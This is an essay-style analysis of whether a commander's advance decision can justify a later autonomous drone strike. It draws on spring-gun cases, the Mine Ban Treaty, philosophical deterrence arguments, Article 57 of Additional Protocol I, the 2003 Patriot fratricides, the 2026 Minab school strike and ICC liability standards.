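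Bohlen and Burns noticed that an owner who relies on a device loses an excuse available to one who stays at home. Householders have an excuse if they shoot someone they reasonably but wrongly take for a dangerous burglar, and they are not liable if a guard they employ makes the same mistake. A person who sets a gun has no such excuse, according to *State v. Green* (1921), the only case they found that had expressly ruled on the point. They thought the decision was sound because, however suspicious the circumstances, a person on the spot might still realise that the intruder is harmless, whereas a gun cannot. One such gun killed a Virginia policeman who was trying the door of a shop.

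In May 1970 Don Ceballos, a Californian whose tools had recently been stolen, wired a loaded pistol to his garage doors. Two days later an unarmed 16-year-old forced the lock, pulled a door open and was shot in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been there. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon and described such devices as "without mercy or discretion". It also held that an absent owner would not be protected even if the boy's behaviour would have frightened a reasonable owner into shooting.

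Applied to war, this rule would excuse a pilot who reasonably mistakes raised hands for raised rifles, but not a commander whose drone makes the same mistake. That is stricter than the law of war, which judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. The strictness makes sense for a shotgun, which cannot detect anything about the person at the door. It makes less sense for a drone that recognises surrender as often as a good pilot would, because the people below would be little worse off without the pilot.

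Bohlen and Burns themselves doubted whether the strict rule should apply to a gun that protects people sleeping in an occupied house, at hours when an innocent visitor is very unlikely. They compared a visitor who comes anyway to a bystander who walks into the path of a carefully aimed shot fired in self-defence. A commander who sends a drone over trenches that civilians left months ago could make the same comparison, but a commander who sends it to a front where soldiers are likely to surrender could not.

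The California judges also objected that if guilt depends on who happens to open the door, the rule gives no guidance to the person deciding whether to set the gun. They therefore refused to let criminal defendants rely on the chance that the intruder turned out to be dangerous. Iowa's legislators later dealt with the problem more directly. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set, in any place, a gun or trap that is meant for a person to trigger and can cause serious injury, so the offence is complete before anyone triggers it.

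Commanders also need a rule they can follow at tm. The facts at tn can settle whether the drone's attack was permissible, but the commander doesn't have them yet when deciding whether to launch. The rule therefore has to refer to things the commander can find out, such as how the drone performed in trials and who is likely to be in the area. It may forbid a launch that would have turned out well, just as the Iowa statute forbids a gun that would have hit only murderers.

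### Mines and the treaty against them

After soldiers lay an anti-personnel mine, the person it injures sets it off by stepping on it, touching it or coming close, which is known as victim activation. A child can set it off just as a soldier can, and it can stay live for decades after the war. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) describes Raheela Bibi, a twelve-year-old Pakistani girl who lost both hands in August 2020 when a mine exploded while she was playing outside with her brothers and sisters.

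The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 responded to injuries like these. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that states that join promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. Earlier UN talks had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree, so Canada and its partners negotiated outside the UN's disarmament system.

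The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger. The Claymore is a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. A soldier may lie in wait and fire it by hand, but may not attach a tripwire and leave. The explosive and the place can be identical, so the legal difference is whether a human decides to fire at tn. The negotiators were mainly concerned about dead and injured civilians, and they did not ban mines designed for vehicles, although those also explode without a human decision. The treaty therefore supports banning one kind of advance decision because of its results. It does not support the view that all advance decisions are invalid, or Asaro's principle that a human must make every decision to kill.

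A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons permits anti-personnel mines on conditions, and it still governs many states that never joined the ban. It requires armies to record where they lay mines. If hand-laid mines have no mechanism to disable themselves, soldiers must fence, mark and watch the minefield, and clear it before they leave. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, and have a backup that deactivates them. No more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 such mines could therefore leave 1,000 that have failed to destroy themselves after a month, and ten that still work after four months.

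A fence warns civilians, a map lets engineers find the mines later, and a timer limits how long the mines can injure anyone. These safeguards make it less likely that the wrong person will encounter a live mine, but they don't enable a mine to distinguish one person from another, so a child who climbs the fence is in as much danger as if it weren't there.

### Why five states left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on February 20, 2026. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to use new weapons. The ministers also promised to follow the law of war. Finland's prime minister described Russia as a long-term danger to Europe.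 Russia never joined the treaty, and Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry complains that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, rather than withdrawing from it. Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty allows no suspension. A state can withdraw after six months' notice, but not while it is at war. Joining the treaty is therefore a decision made in advance, and this clause holds a state to it when the temptation to leave is likely to be strongest. Devitt, in arguing for directives, similarly prefers a judgement made in calm conditions. But war may also give Ukraine, or a commander, a good reason to reconsider an earlier decision.

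The ministers argued that the threat had grown, but did not claim that mines had become better at sparing civilians. In 2025 mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 per cent were civilians. The total includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired, so it overstates the harm from mines alone. Even so, it is hard to see how a greater threat from Russia could make it permissible for a mine to injure a farmer ten years later. At most, the threat could justify running that risk if nothing less dangerous would keep an invader out.

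### Threats that nobody should carry out

Armies lay mines partly to frighten people away, and a minefield that nobody enters has served that purpose without injuring anyone. Some philosophers have asked whether the harm a threat prevents can justify the harm done when the threat fails.

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) is mainly about nuclear weapons. Suppose a government can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliation will kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so it would be wrong. Yet it may be right to form the intention, because only the intention can prevent the attack. For threats of this kind, Kavka therefore rejects the common principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong.

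This leads to a second paradox. Good and rational leaders who know that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it, even though they ought to intend it. They might have to corrupt themselves to become able to form that intention.

Automatic retaliation moves the moral difficulty to tm. Leaders who switch on the machine need not intend anything when the missiles arrive, but in switching it on they accept some chance that it will kill millions for nothing, and they have to show that the deterrence is worth that chance. This justification covers only machines that work as threats. Automatic cyber counter-attacks, one of Devitt's examples, might deter an enemy who knows about them, but the commander in the surrender case sends the drone out to find and attack people, and would count the mission a failure if it attacked nobody.

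### Alexander's Doomsday Machine

Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, imagines a satellite that detects every crime and can tell what the criminal was thinking. It immediately disintegrates anyone who knowingly breaks the law without an excuse, whether by committing murder or by overstaying at a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime.

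Although the satellite sounds monstrous, Alexander compares it with ordinary precautions. Suppose a burglar phones to say that he will search your house tonight, that he has a bad heart, and that you should leave your valuables in plain sight to spare him the strain. You hide them on the top shelf of a closet and go out, and he dies looking for them. Most people would say you did nothing wrong. A castle's owner also doesn't have to drain the moat because a trespasser who can't swim has announced a visit. Alexander thinks the satellite is no different, because in each case someone set on violating another person's rights knowingly exposes himself to a danger that threatens nobody else.

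Alexander then considers whether delay matters morally, since the moat drowns the trespasser at once while a court punishes later. When Alexander reset the imaginary satellite to strike a day, six months or a year after the crime, people in an informal poll saw no moral difference. The poll is slight evidence, but it fits the spring-gun cases. The Iowa judges gave no weight to the five weeks between setting the gun and the shot.

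Alexander concludes that people may arrange harm beforehand, even far more harm than the victim deserves, on two conditions:

- the victim has no right to do the thing that triggers the harm
- the victim has had adequate notice of it

Suppose 500 sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn. According to Alexander, instead of paying deputies to carry them off, the sheriff may put a machine gun on the roof, tell the sunbathers that it will start spraying the lawn with bullets in five minutes, and leave.

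Many readers will take this example as a reason to reject the argument. One weak point is the step from the closet to the gun, because hiding the valuables protects them whether or not the burglar's heart gives out, whereas the gun clears the lawn only by killing people or threatening to. The other is Alexander's reliance on notice. Alexander quotes in the notes an objection from the philosopher Alan Goldman, that warning people you will assault them if they say anything false does not justify the assault. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, also finds it far from obvious how a warning could justify carrying out the harm.

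English judges once accepted something close to Alexander's view. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), they refused compensation to a man who had entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns. The decision caused such an outcry that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set these guns, except in houses at night. Bohlen and Burns thought the judges had confused knowing about a danger with agreeing to be hurt. A trespasser who walks among spring guns hopes to avoid the wires and has not consented to being shot.

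Even if we accept Alexander's two conditions, the bombing of the column meets neither. The soldiers triggered the attack by walking along a road with their hands up, which they had every right to do, and nobody had warned them that the drone would misclassify this. Alexander is also unsure about people who sincerely but mistakenly believe they are acting rightly, and counts ordinary soldiers on the wrong side of a war among them. Since most soldiers think their own side is in the right, this doubt would cover most of the people a military drone is likely to encounter.

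### Quinn's argument from the machine to the judge

Warren Quinn used a similar machine for a different purpose in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985). People usually suppose that a state may threaten criminals with prison because it has the right to imprison them. Quinn reverses the order and derives the right to punish from the right to threaten. In outline:

1. People have a right to protect themselves by making it costly to attack them, for example with a fence that is dangerous to climb.
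2. The cost can protect them even if it falls on the attacker after the attack, because the prospect of it deters.
3. So people may set up a machine that identifies attackers and penalises them afterwards, and that nobody can stop once it is running.
4. If it was permissible to set up the machine, the penalty does not wrong an attacker who could have avoided it.
5. It makes no important moral difference if people impose the penalty themselves because they have no such machine.
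6. So the right to set up the threat also grounds a right to punish.

Cogley calls this the "auto-retaliator" argument in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*. The harm has to come from a threat that protected people against this offender. In *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, Otsuka (1996) disagrees with Quinn's view that punishing someone solely to deter others would wrongly use that person as a means.

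Quinn's argument comes closest of these to the precedent Devitt wanted. If the fourth step is right, a decision at tm can make serious harm to somebody else permissible at tn, without that person's consent or a new decision by anyone. But the step depends on what the victim did. The penalty is fair because the attacker chose to attack and could have avoided the penalty by not attacking. The soldiers in the column, however, could not have escaped the bomb by behaving better.

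### Clean hands

The main objection to such arguments is that they seem to let people do through a machine what would be wrong to do themselves. A judge who hanged people for parking offences would be a murderer, but if building the machine is only self-protection, an engineer could build one that kills people for the same offences and do nothing wrong. Alexander largely accepts this result, saying that if humans may not impose such penalties in person, they have an incentive to leave the work to "monsters or Doomsday Machines".

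A better answer for Quinn is that the right to protect oneself was always limited. It does not allow killing over a parking space, so it does not allow building a machine to do it. The philosopher David Boonin has objected that justifying punishment as self-defence would permit disproportionate penalties and even the punishment of innocent people. Cogley argues that this justification need not permit either, if we understand self-defence properly.

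Quinn, Alexander and the Iowa judges all rely on the idea that harming someone through a machine and harming them in person are either both permissible or both wrong, but they don't all reason in the same direction. Alexander starts from the machine gun on the roof, which he thinks the sheriff may set, and infers that the sheriff could perhaps fire it himself. The judges started from what Edward Briney could do in person and inferred that he could not set the gun. We can't tell from the shared idea alone which case to start from, but the judges' starting point is much firmer, because people have far more settled views about when a person may shoot a trespasser than about imaginary satellites. Starting there also means that a builder can't gain permission to harm someone by building a machine to do it.

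Alexander raises another case without resolving it. A castle's owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in the moat, and can call them off with a whistle. Almost everyone would say the owner has to blow it if the trespasser came only to steal. But then it would be strange if the owner could escape the duty by buying crocodiles that ignore whistles. The same goes for a commander who could fit the drone with a radio link but leaves it out so that nobody will have to decide whether to stop an attack. There can be good reasons to leave out the link, such as the risk that the enemy will use it to find or take over the drone, but sparing the commander a hard decision isn't one of them.

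### What changes when the device can look

The three kinds of device differ in ways that bear on the commander's drone:

| | Spring gun | Anti-personnel mine | Alexander's satellite | Commander's drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None in Katko's case | Fences and signs, if the army follows the rules | Everyone knows about it | The enemy may know that drones are about, but not what they react to |
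| Discrimination | None | None | Perfect | Partial, with errors |
| Recall | The owner can take it down before it fires | Only by clearing it, unless a timer disables it | Impossible after a crime | Possible while the radio link works |
| Who is exposed | Anyone who opens the door | Anyone who steps there, perhaps for decades | Only guilty people | Anyone in the patrol area during the patrol |

Alexander gives the satellite all its advantages by assumption. It discriminates perfectly, so it harms only the people it was meant for, and most of what makes real traps objectionable disappears. No existing weapon is like this, so conclusions about the satellite apply to a real drone only as far as the drone can tell people apart.

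Like the gun and the mine, the drone harms people without a further decision once somebody has set it going. But unlike a tripwire, it can sense what is in front of it and hold fire, so it can follow at least some of the restrictions that would bind a person at the scene. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) invites a similar comparison between the Brineys' shotgun and a security robot, which could better tell a thief from a police officer. A drone also returns when its fuel runs low, so it doesn't stay in place as the mine that injured Raheela Bibi did.

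The drone is also worse than a spring gun because people have less chance of avoiding harm. A spring gun harms only people who come to it, so a fence or a sign can keep them safe, but a drone goes looking for people, who can't avoid it by staying off a marked field. Some of them may not know what would make it attack, and the soldiers in the column did what should have made them safe.

The drone's ability to select targets also makes its mistakes harder to predict. Anyone who lays a mine knows it will injure whoever steps on it, child or soldier, and cannot claim to be surprised. A commander whose drone usually tells soldiers from civilians may reasonably expect it to do so again, and so has a better excuse when it fails. A commander who never asked how often it fails lacks that excuse and is in much the same position as Edward Briney, who could not know who would open the bedroom door.

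## How long the facts behind an order stay true

A commander who releases a patrol drone at noon assumes that civilians have left the area, that the enemy unit there is still fighting, and that destroying its vehicles would help win the battle. All three assumptions may be true at noon and false by evening. Families come back to feed their animals, the unit decides to surrender, or a retreat elsewhere leaves the vehicles with no military value. The order stays the same, so the drone may carry out an evening attack that nobody could lawfully order on the facts at that time.

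The law of war deals with changing facts mainly in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the Protocol, but *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) treats Article 57 as customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

### What Article 57 requires

The article starts with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. It then gives more specific duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

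- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one and that no other rule protects it
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian needs. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a surveillance aircraft that could narrow down the enemy's location before a commander sends in an autonomous weapon. If the commander can spare the aircraft and it would measurably improve identification, the commander must use it. If the enemy would probably shoot it down, or another operation needs it more, the commander may not have to.

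At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the words "plan or decide" might burden junior officers with decisions that belong to their superiors. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) recounts that most delegations still wanted a single provision for everyone, including a junior officer in close combat. The phrase therefore covers both the commander who releases the drone and the headquarters that planned its patrol.

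Article 57 mainly protects civilians, and the soldiers in the surrendering column are not civilians. Another article of the Protocol forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, once the attacker recognises or should recognise this. Verification includes checking that no other rule protects the target, so the commander's duties extend to the column too.

### Who calls off the attack

A separate clause covers facts that change after the planning. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must act. In 1977 this made little practical difference, because a pilot who saw a bus on the bridge could hold the bomb, and a controller who heard about the bus could radio the pilot. The duty fell on whoever could stop the attack, but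 no person can stop an attack by an autonomous weapon patrolling without a radio link.

Jensen argues that every autonomous weapon needs the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from its own sensors, and that states should test for this capacity before they field the weapon. The drone can break off an attack, but a machine has no legal duties, so some person must have the duty to ensure that it does. In effect, the duty to cancel at tn becomes a duty at tm to supply a machine that can detect the relevant changes.

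The words "becomes apparent" are also difficult to apply when no human is watching. When the soldiers raised their hands, the drone's camera recorded it and its software classified them as legitimate targets, but nothing became apparent to any human. Taken literally, the clause would never apply to a commander who switched off the radio at take-off, so armies could avoid the duty by deliberately keeping their commanders uninformed.

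The general duty of constant care rules out that reading. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations, which Jensen helped write, explains that constant care requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia also holds that the parties to a conflict cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. So a commander who could keep a working link to the drone, but for no good reason doesn't, has probably broken the law even before anyone dies. If jamming or deep water makes a link impossible, meeting the duty depends on what the machine can detect.

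### Turning judgement into thresholds

Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, do not expect software to weigh civilian lives against military advantage in the foreseeable future. They think commanders can still comply with Article 57, because people can make that judgement earlier and convert it into numbers.

An officer might decide, for instance, that destroying an enemy tank would justify an expected loss of at most one civilian life. The weapon estimates the expected civilian deaths and breaks off the attack if the estimate is higher. Officers could allow a higher figure for a tank in a large formation, or for one driving towards the front, since it poses a greater threat. They could also set the level of doubt about a person's status at which the weapon must hold fire. If they cannot adjust these values for a particular mission, the commander has to judge whether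 the existing ones suit the place, and not use the weapon there if they don't.

This fits existing law, which judges proportionality by what a commander reasonably expects before an attack rather than by the result. A commander who reasonably expects an attack to kill five civilians, when five would not be excessive, does not break the rule if it unpredictably kills fifteen. Schmitt and Thurnher also accept that a commander may not use one of these weapons if a readily available alternative would achieve the same objective with less civilian harm and without significant extra risk to its operator. That restriction would prevent many of them from being used.

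They concede that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a study of daily life in the target area. If analysts watch a road for a week and find that farmers use it only before eight in the morning, a drone that relies on the study may be safe on the first day but dangerous once the harvest changes when farmers use the road.

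The value of a target can change as well. Schmitt and Thurnher compare an attack on a command post early in a war with the same attack when the enemy is close to defeat. Five civilian deaths that were proportionate in the first case may be excessive in the second, even though the building and the people around it are the same. A threshold an officer set on Monday may therefore be too permissive by Thursday, even if nothing has changed that the drone's cameras could detect.

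Jensen goes further and argues that no rule requires human judgement in selecting targets. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis that anyone or anything may perform, as long as it is done at least as well as people would do it. He borrows a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target through thick cloud. The pilot has not seen the target, gathered the intelligence or analysed the law, and relies on a planning cell and the aircraft's computers. Such attacks are routine. Jensen also mentions the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack.

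The pilot is a good counterexample to the idea that whoever releases a weapon must personally judge the target. The example is weaker support for the patrol drone, because people in the planning cell examined the pilot's target before the flight. Jensen also points out that states disagree. Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, whereas the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2019 that such control should not be an end in itself. This disagreement shows that states have not agreed on a new rule, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the existing one.

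Jensen's position is also less permissive than it first sounds, because he says that states may neither develop nor use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply precautions, including distinction. If trials show that the commander's drone cannot recognise raised hands, his position seems to rule out sending it to a front where soldiers are surrendering.

### Why the ICRC wants judgement nearer the strike

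The ICRC thinks the rules are addressed to human beings and cannot be satisfied by an analysis alone. In the statements that Jensen quotes, it says that those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make "context-specific judgements", and that the design of any AI system they use must enable them to do so. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Article 57 places its duties on people.
2. Those duties call for judgement about the circumstances of a particular attack.
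3. After a launch, the circumstances can change in ways that no threshold anticipates.
4. So people must make the judgement close enough to the attack for it to concern the circumstances in which the attack happens.

The ICRC's 2018 statement refers to judgements that people make "when launching an attack", so it does not require someone to trigger each bomb separately. Schmitt and Thurnher also hold that the decisive judgement is made at launch. Both sides accept that this judgement becomes less reliable as time passes. They disagree about how far a machine's ability to detect changes can compensate, and the answer could vary with the weapon and the place.

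Jensen would reject the first premise, at least as a reason to exclude machines. The third premise is stronger. An officer can write a threshold for the number of civilians near a tank, but it's much harder to write one for villagers who have started celebrating because they heard rumours of a ceasefire.

Shany and Shereshevsky also want human control, but their objection does not depend on changing facts. They object that machines would use force whenever the law allows it. They find some support for requiring human control in the general principles of the law of war and more in human rights law, which they suggest could take priority on concerns that the drafters of the law of war did not foresee. If they are right, an order could be objectionable one minute after launch even if every assumption behind it is still true, so their argument does not help determine how long an order may safely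 run.

### One attack or many

How much a commander can decide before launch depends on what counts as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Suppose the drone takes off at noon, destroys a truck at two and bombs the column at five. Under that definition, the whole patrol could be one attack, or each strike could be a separate attack.

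| Duty | If the whole patrol is one attack | If each strike is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | The commander checks before take-off what the drone is likely to meet | Each target needs checking |
| Weigh civilian harm | Total harm against the patrol's total advantage | The harm from each strike against the advantage of that strike |
| Call it off if facts change | The commander's part may end at take-off | The duty continues until each bomb falls |

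The last row follows from Jensen's view that the person choosing targets must be ready to cancel the attack until it is launched. With artillery, this duty ends when the gun fires, because nobody can recall a shell. If a three-day patrol is a single attack that begins at take-off, the commander's duty to cancel ends three days before the last bomb falls, even though a radio message might still have stopped that bomb.

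The middle row gives another reason to reject this reading. Suppose a patrol carries out five strikes. Four destroy rocket launchers and harm no civilians, and the fifth kills ten people to destroy an empty lorry. The fifth strike is plainly excessive, and destroying the launchers doesn't justify it, even though ten deaths might look proportionate when weighed against the results of the whole patrol.

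Neither side in the dispute needs the broad reading. The ICRC writes of a weapon's consequences "in a specific attack". Schmitt and Thurnher write of the "ensuing attacks" after a launch, so they too seem to expect several attacks from one mission, but they think a commander can assess them all beforehand.

Counting every explosion as a separate attack would go too far the other way. Gunners who fire forty shells at one trench in ten minutes are carrying out one attack, because a single assessment of the facts covers all forty. The same test can apply to drones. Two bombs dropped on the same convoy a minute apart belong to one attack. The bombing of the column three hours later is a different attack, because it hit different people and the only human assessment behind it was five hours old.

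### How fast an assumption ages

A simple model with invented figures shows how much those hours might matter. Suppose an assumption, such as the absence of civilians from the area, has a constant failure rate of 2 per cent an hour. The probability that it still holds after t hours is e^(−0.02t), which falls to one half after about 35 hours.

An order usually depends on more than one assumption. If it depends on three, each failing independently at the same rate, the chance that all three still hold at time t is e^(−0.06t).

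The drone may also detect changes. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of them, stops each time, and resumes only after someone has updated its instructions. Changes it misses then occur at a rate of 0.2 per cent an hour, and the chance of at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−0.002t).

| Hours since someone last checked | One assumption still holds | Three assumptions all hold | One assumption has failed unnoticed, with 90% detection |
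|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 85% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 62% | 24% | 4.7% |
| 72 | 24% | 1% | 13% |

A drone that can detect changes can fly much longer at the same risk, which supports Schmitt and Thurnher. A commander willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed failure could let a drone with no detection fly for about half an hour. With 90 per cent detection the limit would be five hours, and with 99 per cent it would be fifty. States have discussed limits on how long a weapon may operate in their negotiations. Such limits make more sense if they depend on how well the weapon detects changes and how fast things change in the area. A radio check also helps, because the time limit starts again whenever someone confirms the facts.

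If the drone instead went home for good after the first change it detected, only 7.6 per cent of all the missions launched would be continuing on a false assumption at 72 hours, because 69 per cent would have ended safely. But about a quarter of the drones still in the air would have missed a change, compared with fewer than one in fifty at eight hours. When a drone has found nothing unusual for three days, headquarters cannot tell whether nothing has changed in the area or the drone has failed to detect a change.

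### What the model leaves out

The facts behind an order are more likely to change at some times than at others. Soldiers tend to surrender after a bombardment or when they run out of food, and civilians move when a curfew ends. A commander who expects an ultimatum to expire at four o'clock should allow for a higher risk of change in the hour after it.

Assumptions also fail together. A ceasefire could bring civilians back, persuade soldiers to surrender and remove the military value of their vehicles within the same hour. If all three assumptions always failed together, the chance that all of them hold after eight hours would be 85 per cent, higher than the 62 per cent in the table. But every safeguard that relied on one assumption holding when another failed would then fail too. Detection errors can be linked in the same way. Fog, for example, can hide both a white flag and the children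 walking behind it.

Enemies will try to make the assumptions behind an order fail. A unit that learns that the drone ignores ambulances may move its ammunition in them, and one that learns how the drone recognises military trucks may paint civilian trucks to match. Because an enemy can wait for the drone to arrive before acting, an hourly rate can't describe the risk that an assumption will fail.

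The model also counts failed assumptions, not deaths. If civilians return to a village that the drone never flies over, an assumption fails but nobody gets hurt. The drone could also bomb the wrong people because it misidentifies them, even when every assumption about the area still holds. And the model starts every assumption at 100 per cent, as though the commander's information at take-off were always right.

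### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Fox News reports that one was an American fighter and the other was British. Three crew members died. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted the official inquiry. Patriots in that war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. But the system classified one of the friendly aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The restriction failed in the same way that an order to attack only legitimate targets fails when the drone misidentifies the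 column.

The board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone".

Crews were present, but the board described the Patriots' operation as "largely automatic" and said that training had taught the crews to trust the software. SpaceNews summarises the finding as the machines having too much autonomy and the troops too small a role in choosing targets. The board was cautious about causes because each incident involved a complex chain of failures and the data were often insufficient to identify exactly what went wrong.

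In these cases, the outdated assumption was built into the system, rather than being a fact that changed during a mission. The designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have no time to question the software. In the actual war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many friendly flights, even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone. A commander could have known the ratio of friendly sorties to missiles before the first launch and checked it again every morning.

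The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, because at least eight of the nine interceptions worked and no enemy missile caused damage. It still recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But adding a person isn't enough if that person sees only what the software displays and has learned not to doubt it.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They also concluded that the United States had failed in its duty under Article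 57 to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

At the time of the UN report, the United States had not accepted responsibility. The admiral in charge of US Central Command had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose.

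The Pentagon has carried out its own review, and what the public knows of it comes from officials who spoke to journalists. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation in which such officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reported, also citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon would withhold the review until after the November elections at the earliest.

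A Chinese account of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes how the error went uncorrected. American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

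None of these accounts describes an autonomous weapon. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to targets that people have chosen, and the AI helped staff prepare the attack. Minab is therefore evidence about how people verify targets when they expect software to catch their mistakes, not evidence that a machine picked the wrong target after its commander stopped watching.

The delay that mattered at Minab came before the launch, because the order relied on a description of the site that had been wrong for at least seven years. Schmitt and Thurnher measure time from the last human programming, and by that measure a missile launched an hour ago on a fresh order looks safe. Time should instead be measured from when someone last checked the fact behind the order. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that buildings of a certain kind change use at a rate of 5 per cent a year. A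 record that nobody has checked for eight years then has only a 67 per cent chance of being right, however recently the commander signed the order.

Requiring a human decision closer to the strike would have helped only if the person deciding had looked at something newer than the database. A current picture of the coloured walls and the football pitch would have given them good reason to stop, but from the old entry alone they would probably have approved the attack again.

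## Who is liable in law, and what states agreed in 2026

Killing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime, so a prosecutor might want to try the commander for what happened to the column. The obvious starting point is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States and Russia are not parties to it, but national courts can also try war crimes, and many countries have copied the statute's definitions into their own law.

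The statute's list of war crimes includes killing a combatant who has laid down his arms and surrendered. Under the court's Elements of Crimes, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused killed somebody, that the victim was out of the fight, and that the accused was aware of the facts that made this so. The drone's recordings could establish the first two. The third is a problem because the commander was hours away when the soldiers raised their hands and didn't know they had done so.

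### Knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the statute sets the general rule. Unless some other provision applies, people are guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Suppose three commanders release identical drones, and each drone bombs surrendering soldiers:

- A murderous commander has learned that an enemy unit will come down the road with its hands up at five o'clock, and times the patrol to meet it.
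- A reckless commander knows from trials that the drone misses one surrender in twenty, has heard that the enemy is close to giving up, and sends it anyway.
- A careless commander never looked at the trials.

Article 30 clearly covers only the murderous commander. A defence lawyer could still argue that this commander lacked knowledge, because the statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance "exists", and nobody had surrendered at tm. A court is very unlikely to accept that argument from someone who planned the killing around the surrender.

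A reckless commander may deserve severe blame and still not have committed this crime, because the ICC has read "will occur" strictly. In 2009 its judges had to decide whether to send Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia, to trial. They held that "will occur" means something close to certainty, so neither recklessness nor *dolus eventualis* is enough. *Dolus eventualis* is a standard from continental European law under which people are guilty if they foresee a possible result and reconcile themselves to it. An earlier panel of ICC judges had accepted that standard, but later judgments followed the stricter reading.

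Other courts have accepted less, including the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted people who gave orders while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that crimes would result. A commander who orders the use of a drone knowing that it misses nineteen surrenders in twenty would probably meet that test on a front where the enemy is giving up, but might not if the drone misses only one in twenty. Under Additional Protocol I, attacking a surrendered soldier is a grave breach only if the attacker knows about the surrender.

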